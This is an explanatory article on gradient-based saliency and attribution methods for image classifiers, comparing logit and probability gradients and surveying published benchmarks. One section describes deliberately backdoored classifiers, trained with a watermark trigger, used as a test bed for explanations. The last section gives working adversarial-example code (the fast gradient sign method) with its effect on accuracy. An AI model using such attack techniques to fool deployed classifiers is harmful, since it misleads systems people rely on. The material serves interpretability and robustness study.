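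Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look sensible when this implicit density is close to the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained networks whose densities matched that distribution more or less closely, and compared the gradients. They used 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and replaced ReLU with the smooth function softplus because the method requires second derivatives.

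Srinivas and Fleuret used score-matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, to improve the density. It fits the slope of the log-density rather than the density itself, so the unknown constant drops out. It adds two terms to the training loss: the squared length of the logit gradient, and the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Minimizing these terms puts the training images near local maxima of the log-density. Computing the second derivatives exactly would take too much computation, so they estimated the sum by adding a little random noise to the image and measuring the average change in the logit, which takes one extra forward pass.

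Anti-score-matching rewarded large second derivatives, up to a limit, to make the density worse. A fourth network had a penalty only on the length of the logit gradient.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The GAN-test column measures the quality of each network's implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and followed the network's logit gradient to produce images of a chosen class. The column gives the percentage of these images that an independently trained classifier assigned to that class. None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks were smoother and less noisy.

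Srinivas and Fleuret next tested the gradients as explanations. For each picture, they used each network's own gradient to select the least important pixels, replaced them with the picture's mean value, and measured the network's accuracy. If the selected pixels are unimportant, the accuracy should stay high. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But some networks may tolerate damaged pictures better than others, so they ran the test again, using the gradients of all four networks to select pixels for the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-norm networks again did best, and a repetition on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

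In this second version, gradients from other networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This fits the idea that a good-looking gradient largely reflects the images. It is a problem for explaining a particular network, because another network's gradient cannot reveal anything peculiar to that network, even when it scores well.

The experiments support a link between the implicit density and the gradients, but they do not isolate it. The researchers were surprised that the gradient-norm penalty had the highest GAN-test score in the table, because it does not explicitly fit a density. Smoother logits might improve both the density and the gradients. Score-matching was sensitive to its settings. Of the 20 combinations of settings, 13 beat the ordinary network on the GAN-test and 7 did worse. The best scored 85.64%, while one with a respectable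 accuracy of 71.37% scored 40.72%.

The account is weakest for the ordinary networks it was meant to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that normal training aligns the implicit density with the data, perhaps because gradient descent tends to keep gradients small, but they leave the question open. In their measurements, the ordinary network gave noisy pictures a higher density than real ones, so any alignment must be partial. They advise against using logit gradients for explanation unless the network was trained with score-matching or a gradient-norm penalty.

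### Problems with the loss gradient

A shared shift cannot affect the loss gradient, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapidly oscillating function can. In the four-pixel example, add this term to L_2:

0.001 × sin(10,000 × (x_4 - 0.5))

The loss changes by at most 0.001 for any image. At the image in the example, its derivative with respect to pixel 4 goes from -0.710 to 9.290, which is by far the largest entry in the gradient. In general, a sine wave of height e and frequency m can change each derivative by up to e × m, so a high enough frequency can produce any change in the gradient while barely changing the loss.

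This objection is weaker than the one against the logit because the sine wave slightly changes the loss, whereas the shift leaves every prediction unchanged. The sine wave is also easy to detect with a larger step. Brightening pixel 4 by one level on the scale from 0 to 255 and dividing the change in the loss by the size of the step would give a slope within about 0.26 of the value without the sine wave. The example shows that a derivative at a single point can be misleading, which is also true for logits.

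A more common problem is that the loss gradient shrinks when the prediction is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that random effects of training can then easily outweigh the remaining gradient.

### Comparisons on trained classifiers

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, illustrates each side of the problem with one picture. Cai treats the positions in a heatmap as players and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the credit for their joint result, which can be either the logit or the probability.

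In the first picture, which contains a tiger cat and a boxer dog, a ResNet-18's Grad-CAM heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit wrongly highlights the boxer. The heatmap for the probability does not, because it subtracts the other classes' maps in proportion to their probabilities, which removes regions that also support "boxer". The second picture shows an axolotl, which the network recognises with a probability above 1 - 10^-15. Here the probability's gradient is almost zero and its heatmap misses the animal, which the logit heatmap highlights.

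Cai therefore recommends differentiating the sum of the logit and the log-probability. The gradient of this sum does not vanish for confident predictions, and it partly accounts for the rival classes. However, a shared shift in the logits can still change it, because the sum contains the logit. For class 2 in the four-pixel classifier, the gradient is (-4.401, 2.270, 3.691, 0.710). Adding 5x_4 to every logit changes the last entry to 5.710, so pixel 4's entry goes from the smallest in magnitude to the largest.

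Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. An explanation is hard to score when nobody knows which pixels caused the prediction, so they built classifiers for which the cause is known. They retrained networks on data in which some pictures carried a watermark and a false label, until the watermark alone was enough to produce that label. On CIFAR-10, one such network gave the false label to practically every watermarked picture but classified 92.8% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 94.3% for a normal network.

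A good map of the false label should mark the watermark. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the watermark each map covered, and how often the network still predicted the false label after they replaced the marked pixels with those of the clean picture. They tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs.

Plain gradients, closely related methods, and methods that add up gradients along a path of images all covered more of the watermark when they explained the logit than when they explained the probability. Grad-CAM and a similar method did better with the probability. On the replacement measure, neither output was consistently better for plain gradients. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues also tried the contrastive output that Wang and Wang proposed, but for plain gradients it did not do as well as the logit.

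This is the best evidence for differentiating the logit, but it comes from an unusual situation. A watermark that makes the network assign every picture to one class probably acts largely through that class's logit, so taking the other classes into account adds little. In the photograph of the cat and the boxer, by contrast, each animal is evidence for its own class.

Other results conflict with the benchmark. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a method that adds up gradients along a path. Methods of this kind did better with logits in the watermark test. Here, switching from the probability to the logit worsened the method's DiffID score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.13 on average. DiffID is based on inserting and deleting the pixels that a map marks as important. The paper attributes the worse scores to saturated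 logits having small or unstable gradients, although the probability is usually what saturates.

Lerma and Lucas compare outputs before and after softmax and give a better reason for using the probability. A path of images usually includes some that the classifier is still unsure about, so the probability's gradient does not vanish along the whole path. They favour the probability in general, but say Grad-CAM may do better with the logit because it uses the gradient at a single image, where the probability's gradient can vanish. Yang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better with the probability. So far, the better output seems to depend on the method, the measure and the images.

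### Matching the output to the question

Part of the disagreement arises because the outputs answer different questions.

| Output | Question its gradient answers | Does a shared shift change it? | Does it fade when the classifier is sure of class c? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit z_c | What would raise this class's raw score? | yes | no |
| Log-probability (negative loss) | What would make this class more probable, given all its rivals? | no | yes |
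| Log-odds | The same question as for the log-probability | no | no |
| z_c - z_k | What would favour class c over class k? | no | no |

The logit suits questions about what a network associates with a class, including features that other classes share. Simonyan and colleagues chose it for synthesising images because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. The loss gradient suits questions about the prediction itself, such as which change to the image would most quickly make the network classify a tench as a goldfish.

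For a confident prediction, the log-odds avoids the main weakness of each. In the PyTorch program, it takes three lines:

```python
others = torch.cat([logits[0, :c], logits[0, c + 1:]])
log_odds = logits[0, c] - torch.logsumexp(others, dim=0)
(gradient,) = torch.autograd.grad(log_odds, image)
```

Computing the log-odds from the logits, rather than from a probability that may have rounded to 1, also avoids the rounding problem. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to the chosen logit is always 1, and the derivatives with respect to the other logits sum to -1. Yu and colleagues caution, in their work on weight gradients, that this ensures only that the signal doesn't vanish at the logits. The same limit applies to pixels, since the input gradient will still be small if the logits hardly respond to the image.

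The difference between two logits is the most specific choice. For the photograph with the cat and the boxer, the gradient of the tiger cat logit minus the boxer logit shows how small changes to each pixel would shift the network's output between those two classes, regardless of the other 998.

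## Saliency maps, from the 2013 experiments to a 2026 benchmark

The gradient for a ResNet-50 image is 150,528 signed numbers, whichever output the investigator differentiates. Displaying them as an image requires a few more choices. Most later work starts from the choices Simonyan and colleagues made in 2013, in the same paper as their synthesised class images. They called the result a class saliency map.

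### From the gradient to a map

Simonyan and colleagues began with the linear classifier, where they took the size of a pixel's weight as the pixel's importance for the class. The logit of a deep network is not a linear function of the pixels, but close to a given image x_0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

z_c(x) ≈ z_c(x_0) + grad z_c(x_0) · (x - x_0)

The derivatives now serve as the weights, so their absolute values rank the pixels. For class 2 of the four-pixel classifier, the expansion around the example image is z_2 ≈ -2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3, which is exact until a hidden unit switches on or off. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 tie for first, and pixel 4, whose derivative is 0, comes last.

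The paper also gives a second interpretation of the derivatives. The pixels with the largest derivatives need the smallest change to move the score by a given amount, and one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. The claim about the size of the change follows from calculus, but the claim about where the pixels lie is a guess about trained networks and needs evidence.

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest absolute value among its three channel derivatives, which produces a greyscale map. A pixel with derivatives of 0.3, -0.6 and 0.3 for red, green and blue therefore gets a value of 0.6, even though brightening all three channels equally would not change the logit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) instead sums the channels before taking the absolute value, which would give the same pixel a value of 0.

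Dropping the signs also discards information, but the sign is often hard to use in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may help the class "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a light background may hurt it, so the signs can be opposite even though the ball matters in both pictures. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

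Once the PyTorch program has computed the logit gradient, the map takes one more line:

```python
saliency = gradient[0].abs().amax(dim=0)
```

A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, so simply rescaling the values to run from black to white can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile before displaying the map.

Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, just as their classifier averaged its predictions over ten versions. Averaging the maps probably removed some speckle as well.

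The deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus published the same year, also works backwards from a unit to the pixels, but its result is not always a true gradient. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its calculation matches backpropagation except at the ReLU steps. Backpropagation keeps a derivative if the hidden unit was active, while the deconvolutional network keeps it if the derivative is positive. For z_2 in the four-pixel classifier, the derivatives with respect to the hidden values are 0, 2 and 1. Backpropagation discards the last one because unit 3 is inactive, and the result is (-2, 2, 2, 0). The deconvolutional rule keeps it and gives (-2, 1, 3, 1), which would be the gradient for an image that also activated unit 3.

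### From the map to a box

To test whether the map finds the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered it in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants named up to five classes for each picture and drew a box for each class. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a picture counted as correct if one of the five had the right class and a box whose overlap with a labelled box exceeded 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of the same size pass if one is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width.

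A saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, and it does not provide a box around the whole object. The method therefore used the map as a starting point for GraphCut, an algorithm that separates a picture into foreground and background by colour.

1. Pixels above the 95% quantile of the map supplied the colours of the foreground. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, that would be about 2,500 pixels.
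2. Pixels below the 30% quantile supplied the colours of the background.
3. GraphCut assigned every pixel to one or the other.
4. The largest connected piece of foreground became the object, and the smallest box around it became the answer.

They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes. Because both thresholds are relative, the method always draws a box, even for a class that is not in the picture.

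| Entry | Trained with location labels? | Top-5 localisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map and GraphCut, 2013 | no | 46.4% |
| Challenge winner, 2013 | yes | 29.9% |
| The same group's entry, 2012 | yes | 50.0% |

The network was trained only on class labels, so a localization error of 46.4% was a striking result. The figure understates how well the method located objects, because it also counts every picture that the network misclassified. The network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation pictures. If it was similar on the test pictures, the right class was among the network's five guesses for about 82% of them and the method drew a good box for about 54%, or roughly two thirds of the pictures the network classified correctly.

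It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to the gradient. The 2012 entry used an older kind of classifier, so part of the improvement over it may come from better classification rather than better boxes. Some of the success is also due to GraphCut. The paper doesn't report how well GraphCut does when started from the middle of the picture instead of from the map, which matters because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be large and central.

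### Sensitivity and contribution

The argument from the linear classifier does not distinguish a pixel's sensitivity from its contribution. The weight w_i is the sensitivity, the rate at which the logit changes with pixel i, while the contribution is w_i x_i, the amount the pixel adds to the logit. A black pixel (x_i = 0) with a large weight has high sensitivity but contributes nothing.

The black pixel 3 of the four-pixel image is such a case. It added nothing to z_2, but its derivative is 2, so a saliency map ranks it equal to pixel 2, which is white and added 2 to the logit. The map correctly shows the effect of changing the pixels, but it would mislead anyone who read it as showing how much each pixel contributed to the logit.

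Gradient-times-input is the simplest attempt to measure contribution: it multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, as in the linear case. Its weakness is that it uses the derivative at one image only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function F(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient-times-input gives x no credit for the rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image x', which stands for the absence of any content and is usually all black. The method blends the baseline into the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's derivative over the blends, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

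contribution_i = (x_i - x'_i) × (average of dF/dx_i on the straight line from x' to x)

In the example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, so x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full increase in the output. The contributions always add up to F(x) - F(x'), a property called completeness. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes the method as a principled way to split a prediction into one term per pixel.

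The output saturates in much the same way for photographs. In the examples in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the output for the correct class rises early as the input goes from black to the full photograph and then hardly changes, so the gradient at the full photograph doesn't reflect most of the rise.

The drawback is that the result depends on the baseline, which is easy to see with the four-pixel classifier. The table shows a breakdown of the change in z_2 from each of three baselines.

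| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Derivative of z_2 | -2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Contribution, black baseline | -1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution, mid-grey baseline | 0 | 0.75 | -1.25 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Contribution, white baseline | 1 | 0 | -2.667 | -0.333 | -2 |

Against black, pixel 2 gets the most credit and pixel 3 none. Against white, pixel 2 gets none and pixel 3 has the largest value in the table. All three rows are correct, because each answers a different question: why is z_2 what it is, rather than what it would be for a black, grey or white image? (The black row is the same as gradient-times-input. The classifier has no added constants, so dimming the whole image never switches a hidden unit.)

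A pixel with the same colour as the baseline cannot receive credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that, with a black baseline, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Using a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline avoids the fixed colour but gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise works if one averages over many baselines, but one still has to choose the kind of noise.

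The choice of baseline makes a measurable difference in full-size networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tests ordinary integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18. The DiffID score, for which higher is better, was 0.156 with a zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the contributions account for the whole output, and they report that a black image meets this condition for image networks. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, dispute this for object detectors, because the detector they tested still produced boxes and class scores for a black image. A black image does not meet the condition for the four-pixel classifier's probabilities either.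 Its logits are all 0 and every class has a probability of one third, so completeness requires the contributions to p_2 to add up to the difference from the baseline, 0.245 - 0.333 = -0.089, rather than to the prediction itself.

Gradient-times-input also has a baseline, the image whose values are all zero, though users seldom state it. In the PyTorch program, multiplying the gradient by the pixel values from 0 to 1 compares the picture with black. Multiplying it by the normalised values compares the picture with the mean colour, because normalisation moves that colour to zero. Two programs that both use gradient-times-input can therefore produce different maps from the same network and photograph.

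### Why raw maps look noisy

A raw gradient map of a photograph usually shows bright points concentrated roughly around the object, with speckle all over the picture. Bau finds the fine detail suspicious. If two bright pixels lie on a dog's ear, the dark pixel between them is probably part of the same shape, so it is implausible that it doesn't matter.

Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the derivative might fluctuate so sharply with small changes to the image that its value at any single image means little. To examine the second possibility, they added imperceptible noise to a photograph and followed the derivatives of one pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the pixel's derivatives changed greatly compared with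 the largest entry in the gradient.

This is unsurprising in a full-size ReLU network, because even a tiny change to the image usually switches some hidden units on or off, and the logit gradient jumps each time.

SmoothGrad averages the jumps away. It adds random noise to the picture n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum_i grad z_c(x + e_i)

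Each e_i contains one random number per pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. By trial and error, Smilkov and colleagues settled on an s of 10% to 20% of the picture's range of values. The maps changed little beyond 50 copies. In PyTorch:

```python
total = torch.zeros_like(image)
for _ in range(50):
    noisy = image.detach() + 0.15 * torch.randn_like(image)
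    noisy.requires_grad_(True)
    score = model((noisy - mean) / std)[0, c]
    total += torch.autograd.grad(score, noisy)[0]
smooth_map = (total / 50)[0].abs().amax(dim=0)
```

For the four-pixel classifier, we can work out the average over infinitely many copies. With s = 0.2, hidden unit 3 is off for the original image but on in about 7% of the copies, and unit 2 is off in about 7%. Averaging changes the gradient of z_2 from (-2, 2, 2, 0) to (-1.851, 1.777, 1.926, 0.074). Pixel 4 now has a small nonzero entry because it affects the logit in some of the copies.

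Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 pictures, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. Adding noise to the pictures during training also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

A cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, which gives the gradient of the mean logit over those copies rather than of the original logit. If the fluctuations this removes are irrelevant to the network's decisions, the smoothed function is the better one to explain. For instance, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 would nearly erase the tiny sine wave that distorted the loss gradient in the earlier example. But if the network relies on fine detail,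 smoothing hides that reliance.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that much of the speckle is real in this sense. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLU and with rounded-off versions of it, repeating each experiment with ten random starts. Even without any averaging, the fine speckle in the plain gradient decreased as the activation function became rounder, so the speckle depends at least partly on the function the network has learned. They treat the gap between the original and the smoothed maps as a loss of faithfulness, which SmoothGrad's users accept in exchange for more legible maps.

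Differentiation itself also exaggerates fine detail, which is why such a small sine wave could dominate the gradient. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general form of this exaggeration and that averaging over perturbed images reduces it.

Some of the pattern comes from the max-pooling layers, which pass each window's derivative to a single position, leaving holes. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces a checkerboard pattern in gradients to these layers and reports less of the fine pattern with average-pooling, which shares the derivative among all positions. The holes are not evidence about the picture. Both sides are therefore partly right, since the speckle reflects both what the network learned and how its layers route derivatives.

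### Thirteen methods on eight networks

For years, the main evidence for preferring one kind of saliency map over another was a set of well-chosen pictures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared them much more systematically. It applied 13 methods to eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which people have marked the exact outline of the object. Each map was for the class that the network predicted.

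One of the networks was ResNet-50, and the others were vision transformers of various designs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. ViT-B/16, the simplest of the transformers, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The first location score is the share of pictures in which the map's brightest pixel falls inside the box around the object. The second is the share of the map's total brightness, or energy, that falls within the object's outline. Times are averages over the networks.

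| Method | Peak in box, ResNet-50 | Peak in box, ViT-B/16 | Energy on object, ResNet-50 | Energy on object, ViT-B/16 | Time per map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 32 ms |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 22 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | | | 480 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 21 ms |
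| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 27 ms |
| Covering patches | 0.95 | 0.76 | | | 11,011 ms |

The first row is the baseline for the others. The boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, so a random point lands in one at a rate of about 0.61. The plain gradient clearly improves on this baseline on ResNet-50, with 0.82, but barely does on ViT-B/16, with 0.65.

The plain gradient does better on the energy score. The outlines cover only 18% of the picture on average, but on ResNet-50 they contain 44% of the map's energy. Very roughly, a pixel on the object is 3.6 times as bright as one in the background. On ViT-B/16 it is about twice as bright. These results support the 2013 guess that sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object, but more than half of the gradient's energy lies off the object in both networks.

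SmoothGrad raised the peak score on ResNet-50 from 0.82 to 0.97 but the energy score only from 0.44 to 0.46. Averaging apparently removed the isolated bright pixels that had put the peak in the wrong place, but the map was hardly more concentrated on the object. Both scores improved on ViT-B/16.

SmoothGrad's clearest gain was in stability. Nishankar and colleagues changed each picture slightly three times and recorded the largest change in the map, so lower scores mean steadier maps. SmoothGrad scored 0.242 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.770 for the plain gradient, and 0.699 on ViT-B/16, compared with 2.692. A method that averages over noise ought to do well on this test. Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a blank map would be perfectly stable. Attention rollout, which follows the attention between patches and ignores the chosen class, had by far the steadiest maps on ViT-B/16, with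 a score of 0.090. Its maps were nearly flat, and their peak fell in the box for 64% of the pictures.

The times separate fast methods from slow ones but are not reliable enough to rank the fast ones. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and the plain gradient took 32, even though SmoothGrad computes a gradient for every noisy copy and so cannot require less work than a single plain gradient. The difference probably comes from batching or start-up overhead. The method that covers one patch after another really is slower, at 11 seconds per picture, and its peak scores were no better than SmoothGrad's on either network.

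The benchmark mainly tested whether a method that does well on one network also does well on others. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by peak score on each network and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between two networks was only 0.35. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one of the EfficientViT networks, which use a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM tied for the best peak score on ResNet-50, at 0.98, but had the worst on that EfficientViT, at 0.55, which is below the score for random points. Recommendations from a decade of work on convolutional networks therefore need checking again for each new design.

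Different methods often disagree even on a single network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct before stating what the map is supposed to measure. For example, an accurate map of sensitivity can be a poor map of contribution, and vice versa.

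### What a location score measures

A location score is the right test for someone who wants to find objects, as in the 2013 challenge, but the box version is weak. It checks only whether the brightest pixel falls in the box, and most of the boxes are large and central, so a map that always peaked near the middle, whatever the picture, would do well. On Swin-B, one of the transformers, Grad-CAM's peak fell in the box for nearly every picture, but only 51% of its energy lay on the object. Nishankar and colleagues therefore rely on the energy score.

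Using either score to judge explanations also assumes that the network relies on the object. For the classifier that recognises horses by a watermark, an accurate map would get an energy score near zero, while an inaccurate map that traced the horse would get a high score. Less extreme cases are common. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also mark the leaf it sits on. The leaf may well have helped the network, since these butterflies are often found on such plants, but every bright pixel on the leaf lowers the score.

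A map can also score highly because it reflects the picture instead of the network. Smilkov and colleagues point out that methods that multiply by the pixel values can copy an edge from the photograph into the map even if the gradient has no edge there. Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones is one way to check how much of a map depends on what the network learned.

Nishankar and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness directly. They altered 224 input values at a time, 20 times per picture, and correlated the change in the network's output with the map's values at those points. The average correlation for every method on every network lay between -0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. Altering well under 1% of the picture may affect the output too little, and they limit their conclusion to these settings. For a second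 faithfulness measure, they removed more of the picture at each step. The plain gradient scored 0.138 on ResNet-50 and -0.050 on ViT-B/16 on this measure, but the differences between methods fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

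## Changing the image along its gradient

A saliency map shows the size of each derivative, but the gradient also gives a direction in which to change the image. A researcher can take a step in that direction and check whether the network's prediction changes. One small step is often enough to make an ordinary classifier misclassify the image. After many steps, the classifier may be almost certain of whatever class the researcher chose, even though the image still looks like noise. Networks trained to resist such changes behave quite differently.

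### One step with the signs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It raises the loss for the correct class c by changing every pixel value by the same small amount e:

x' = x + e × sign(grad L_c)

The method uses only the signs because they give the best step when the limit applies to each pixel separately. To push a picture towards a different class, one uses that class's loss and subtracts. For the tench photograph and the goldfish loss, the PyTorch program needs one more line:

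```python
altered = (image.detach() - 2 / 255 * gradient.sign()).clamp(0, 1)
```

If class 1 is the correct class for the four-pixel image, the loss gradient is (-0.599, -0.270, 0.309, 0.290), so the method darkens pixels 1 and 2 and brightens pixels 3 and 4. With e = 0.1, the logit of class 1 falls from 2 to 1.6 and the logit of class 2 rises from 1 to 1.2. The prediction changes to class 2 only when e exceeds one sixth, an easily visible change of about 43 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. In a full-size photograph of a panda, Goodfellow and colleagues needed an e of only 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store, to make the network GoogLeNet classify it as a gibbon.

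They explain the difference by the number of pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the sign step changes it by

e × (|w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_n|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays at e, but the change to the score grows with n. Take m = 0.01 and a change of one step in 255 to every value. With four pixels the score moves by 0.00016. With 150,528 values it moves by 5.9, which is enough to multiply the odds of a class more than 300 times. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equally large, they typically move the score by only 0.015.

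This argument is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and altering the images with e = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because engineers choose near-linear components such as ReLU to make training easier. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered with the same e, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

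Researchers dispute whether near-linearity is the right explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from a picture to its altered copy and found that it crossed many of the network's linear regions, more than a line in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation. The finding does rule out a single linear region, but near-linearity only requires the slopes to stay roughly similar from one region to the next, and counting regions doesn't measure that. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives what seems a better objection. Attacks that take several small steps and recompute the gradient each time work better than a single step, but recomputing would gain little if the network were nearly linear.

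### The attack on handwritten digits

The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) applies the method to a small convolutional network that classifies digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images. The test uses 10,000 images.

| Change per pixel, e | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.12% |
| 0.05 | 96.05% |
| 0.1 | 87.43% |
| 0.15 | 71.08% |
| 0.2 | 48.59% |
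| 0.25 | 27.18% |
| 0.3 | 14.11% |

A change of 0.05 lowers the network's accuracy by 3 percentage points, and increasing the change from 0.15 to 0.2 lowers it by 22. At 0.3, accuracy is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Inkawhich notes that the changes become visible at about 0.15, although people can still read the digits at 0.3. These changes are much larger than the one to the panda, which fits the linear argument because an MNIST picture has only 784 pixels.

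The tutorial's code computes the gradient for normalised pixels but adds the step to pixels on the scale from 0 to 1. This mismatch is harmless because the code uses only the gradient's signs, and the gradients on the two scales differ only by division by a positive number, which doesn't change the signs. If the code added a multiple of the gradient itself, the step would be too small by a factor of about 3.2.

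### Many steps towards a class

Simonyan and colleagues wanted a picture of what a network had learned about a class in general, so they took many steps and did not start from a photograph. They searched for the image I that maximises

z_c(I) - λ × |I|²

where |I|² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the logit could grow without limit as the pixel values became more extreme. The search started from an image of zeros, which for their network meant the average training picture, and they added that average back at the end.

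For a linear classifier, we can solve this directly. The derivative with respect to pixel i is w_i - 2λx_i, which is zero when x_i = w_i/(2λ), so the best image is a scaled copy of the class's weights. For class 2 of the four-pixel classifier, the best image is (-2, 1, 3, 1) divided by 2λ, a scaled copy of the logit gradient when hidden unit 3 is on. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search finds only a local maximum.

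The class was less visible in pictures made by maximising its probability than in those made by maximising its logit. The probability can rise just because rival classes' scores fall. The logit pictures often combined several aspects of a class's appearance in one image.

The outcome can be worse with the cross-entropy loss and no penalty. The University of Toronto course notebook *Optimizing the Input* starts from random pixels and adjusts them to lower the loss for "Samoyed", a fluffy white dog, in AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

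| Step | Loss | Probability of "Samoyed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.904 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 4.000 | 0.018 |
| 40 | 0.620 | 0.538 |
| 60 | 0.059 | 0.943 |
| 90 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

No dog is visible in the final picture, which the lecturer calls "a disappointment". The code leaves out the normalisation that AlexNet expects and never switches the network to evaluation mode, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But other networks give much the same result.

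In *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, the programmer blbadger maximised the logit of Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, with a penalty on the pixel values. Most classes still gave muddled pictures, though washing machines were vaguely recognisable. Blurring the image slightly during the first three quarters of the steps helped much more, and ants, badgers and tractors began to appear. Resizing the image between steps also helped.

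These pictures are smooth because the programmer blurred them during the search. The blur stops the search from settling on fine patterns that raise the logit but mean nothing to a person. It was the same for every class, so the differences between the badger and the tractor must come from what the network learned.

### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the attack as a defence. They trained a network on both original and altered pictures, making new alterations as the weights changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90% for two kinds of noise.

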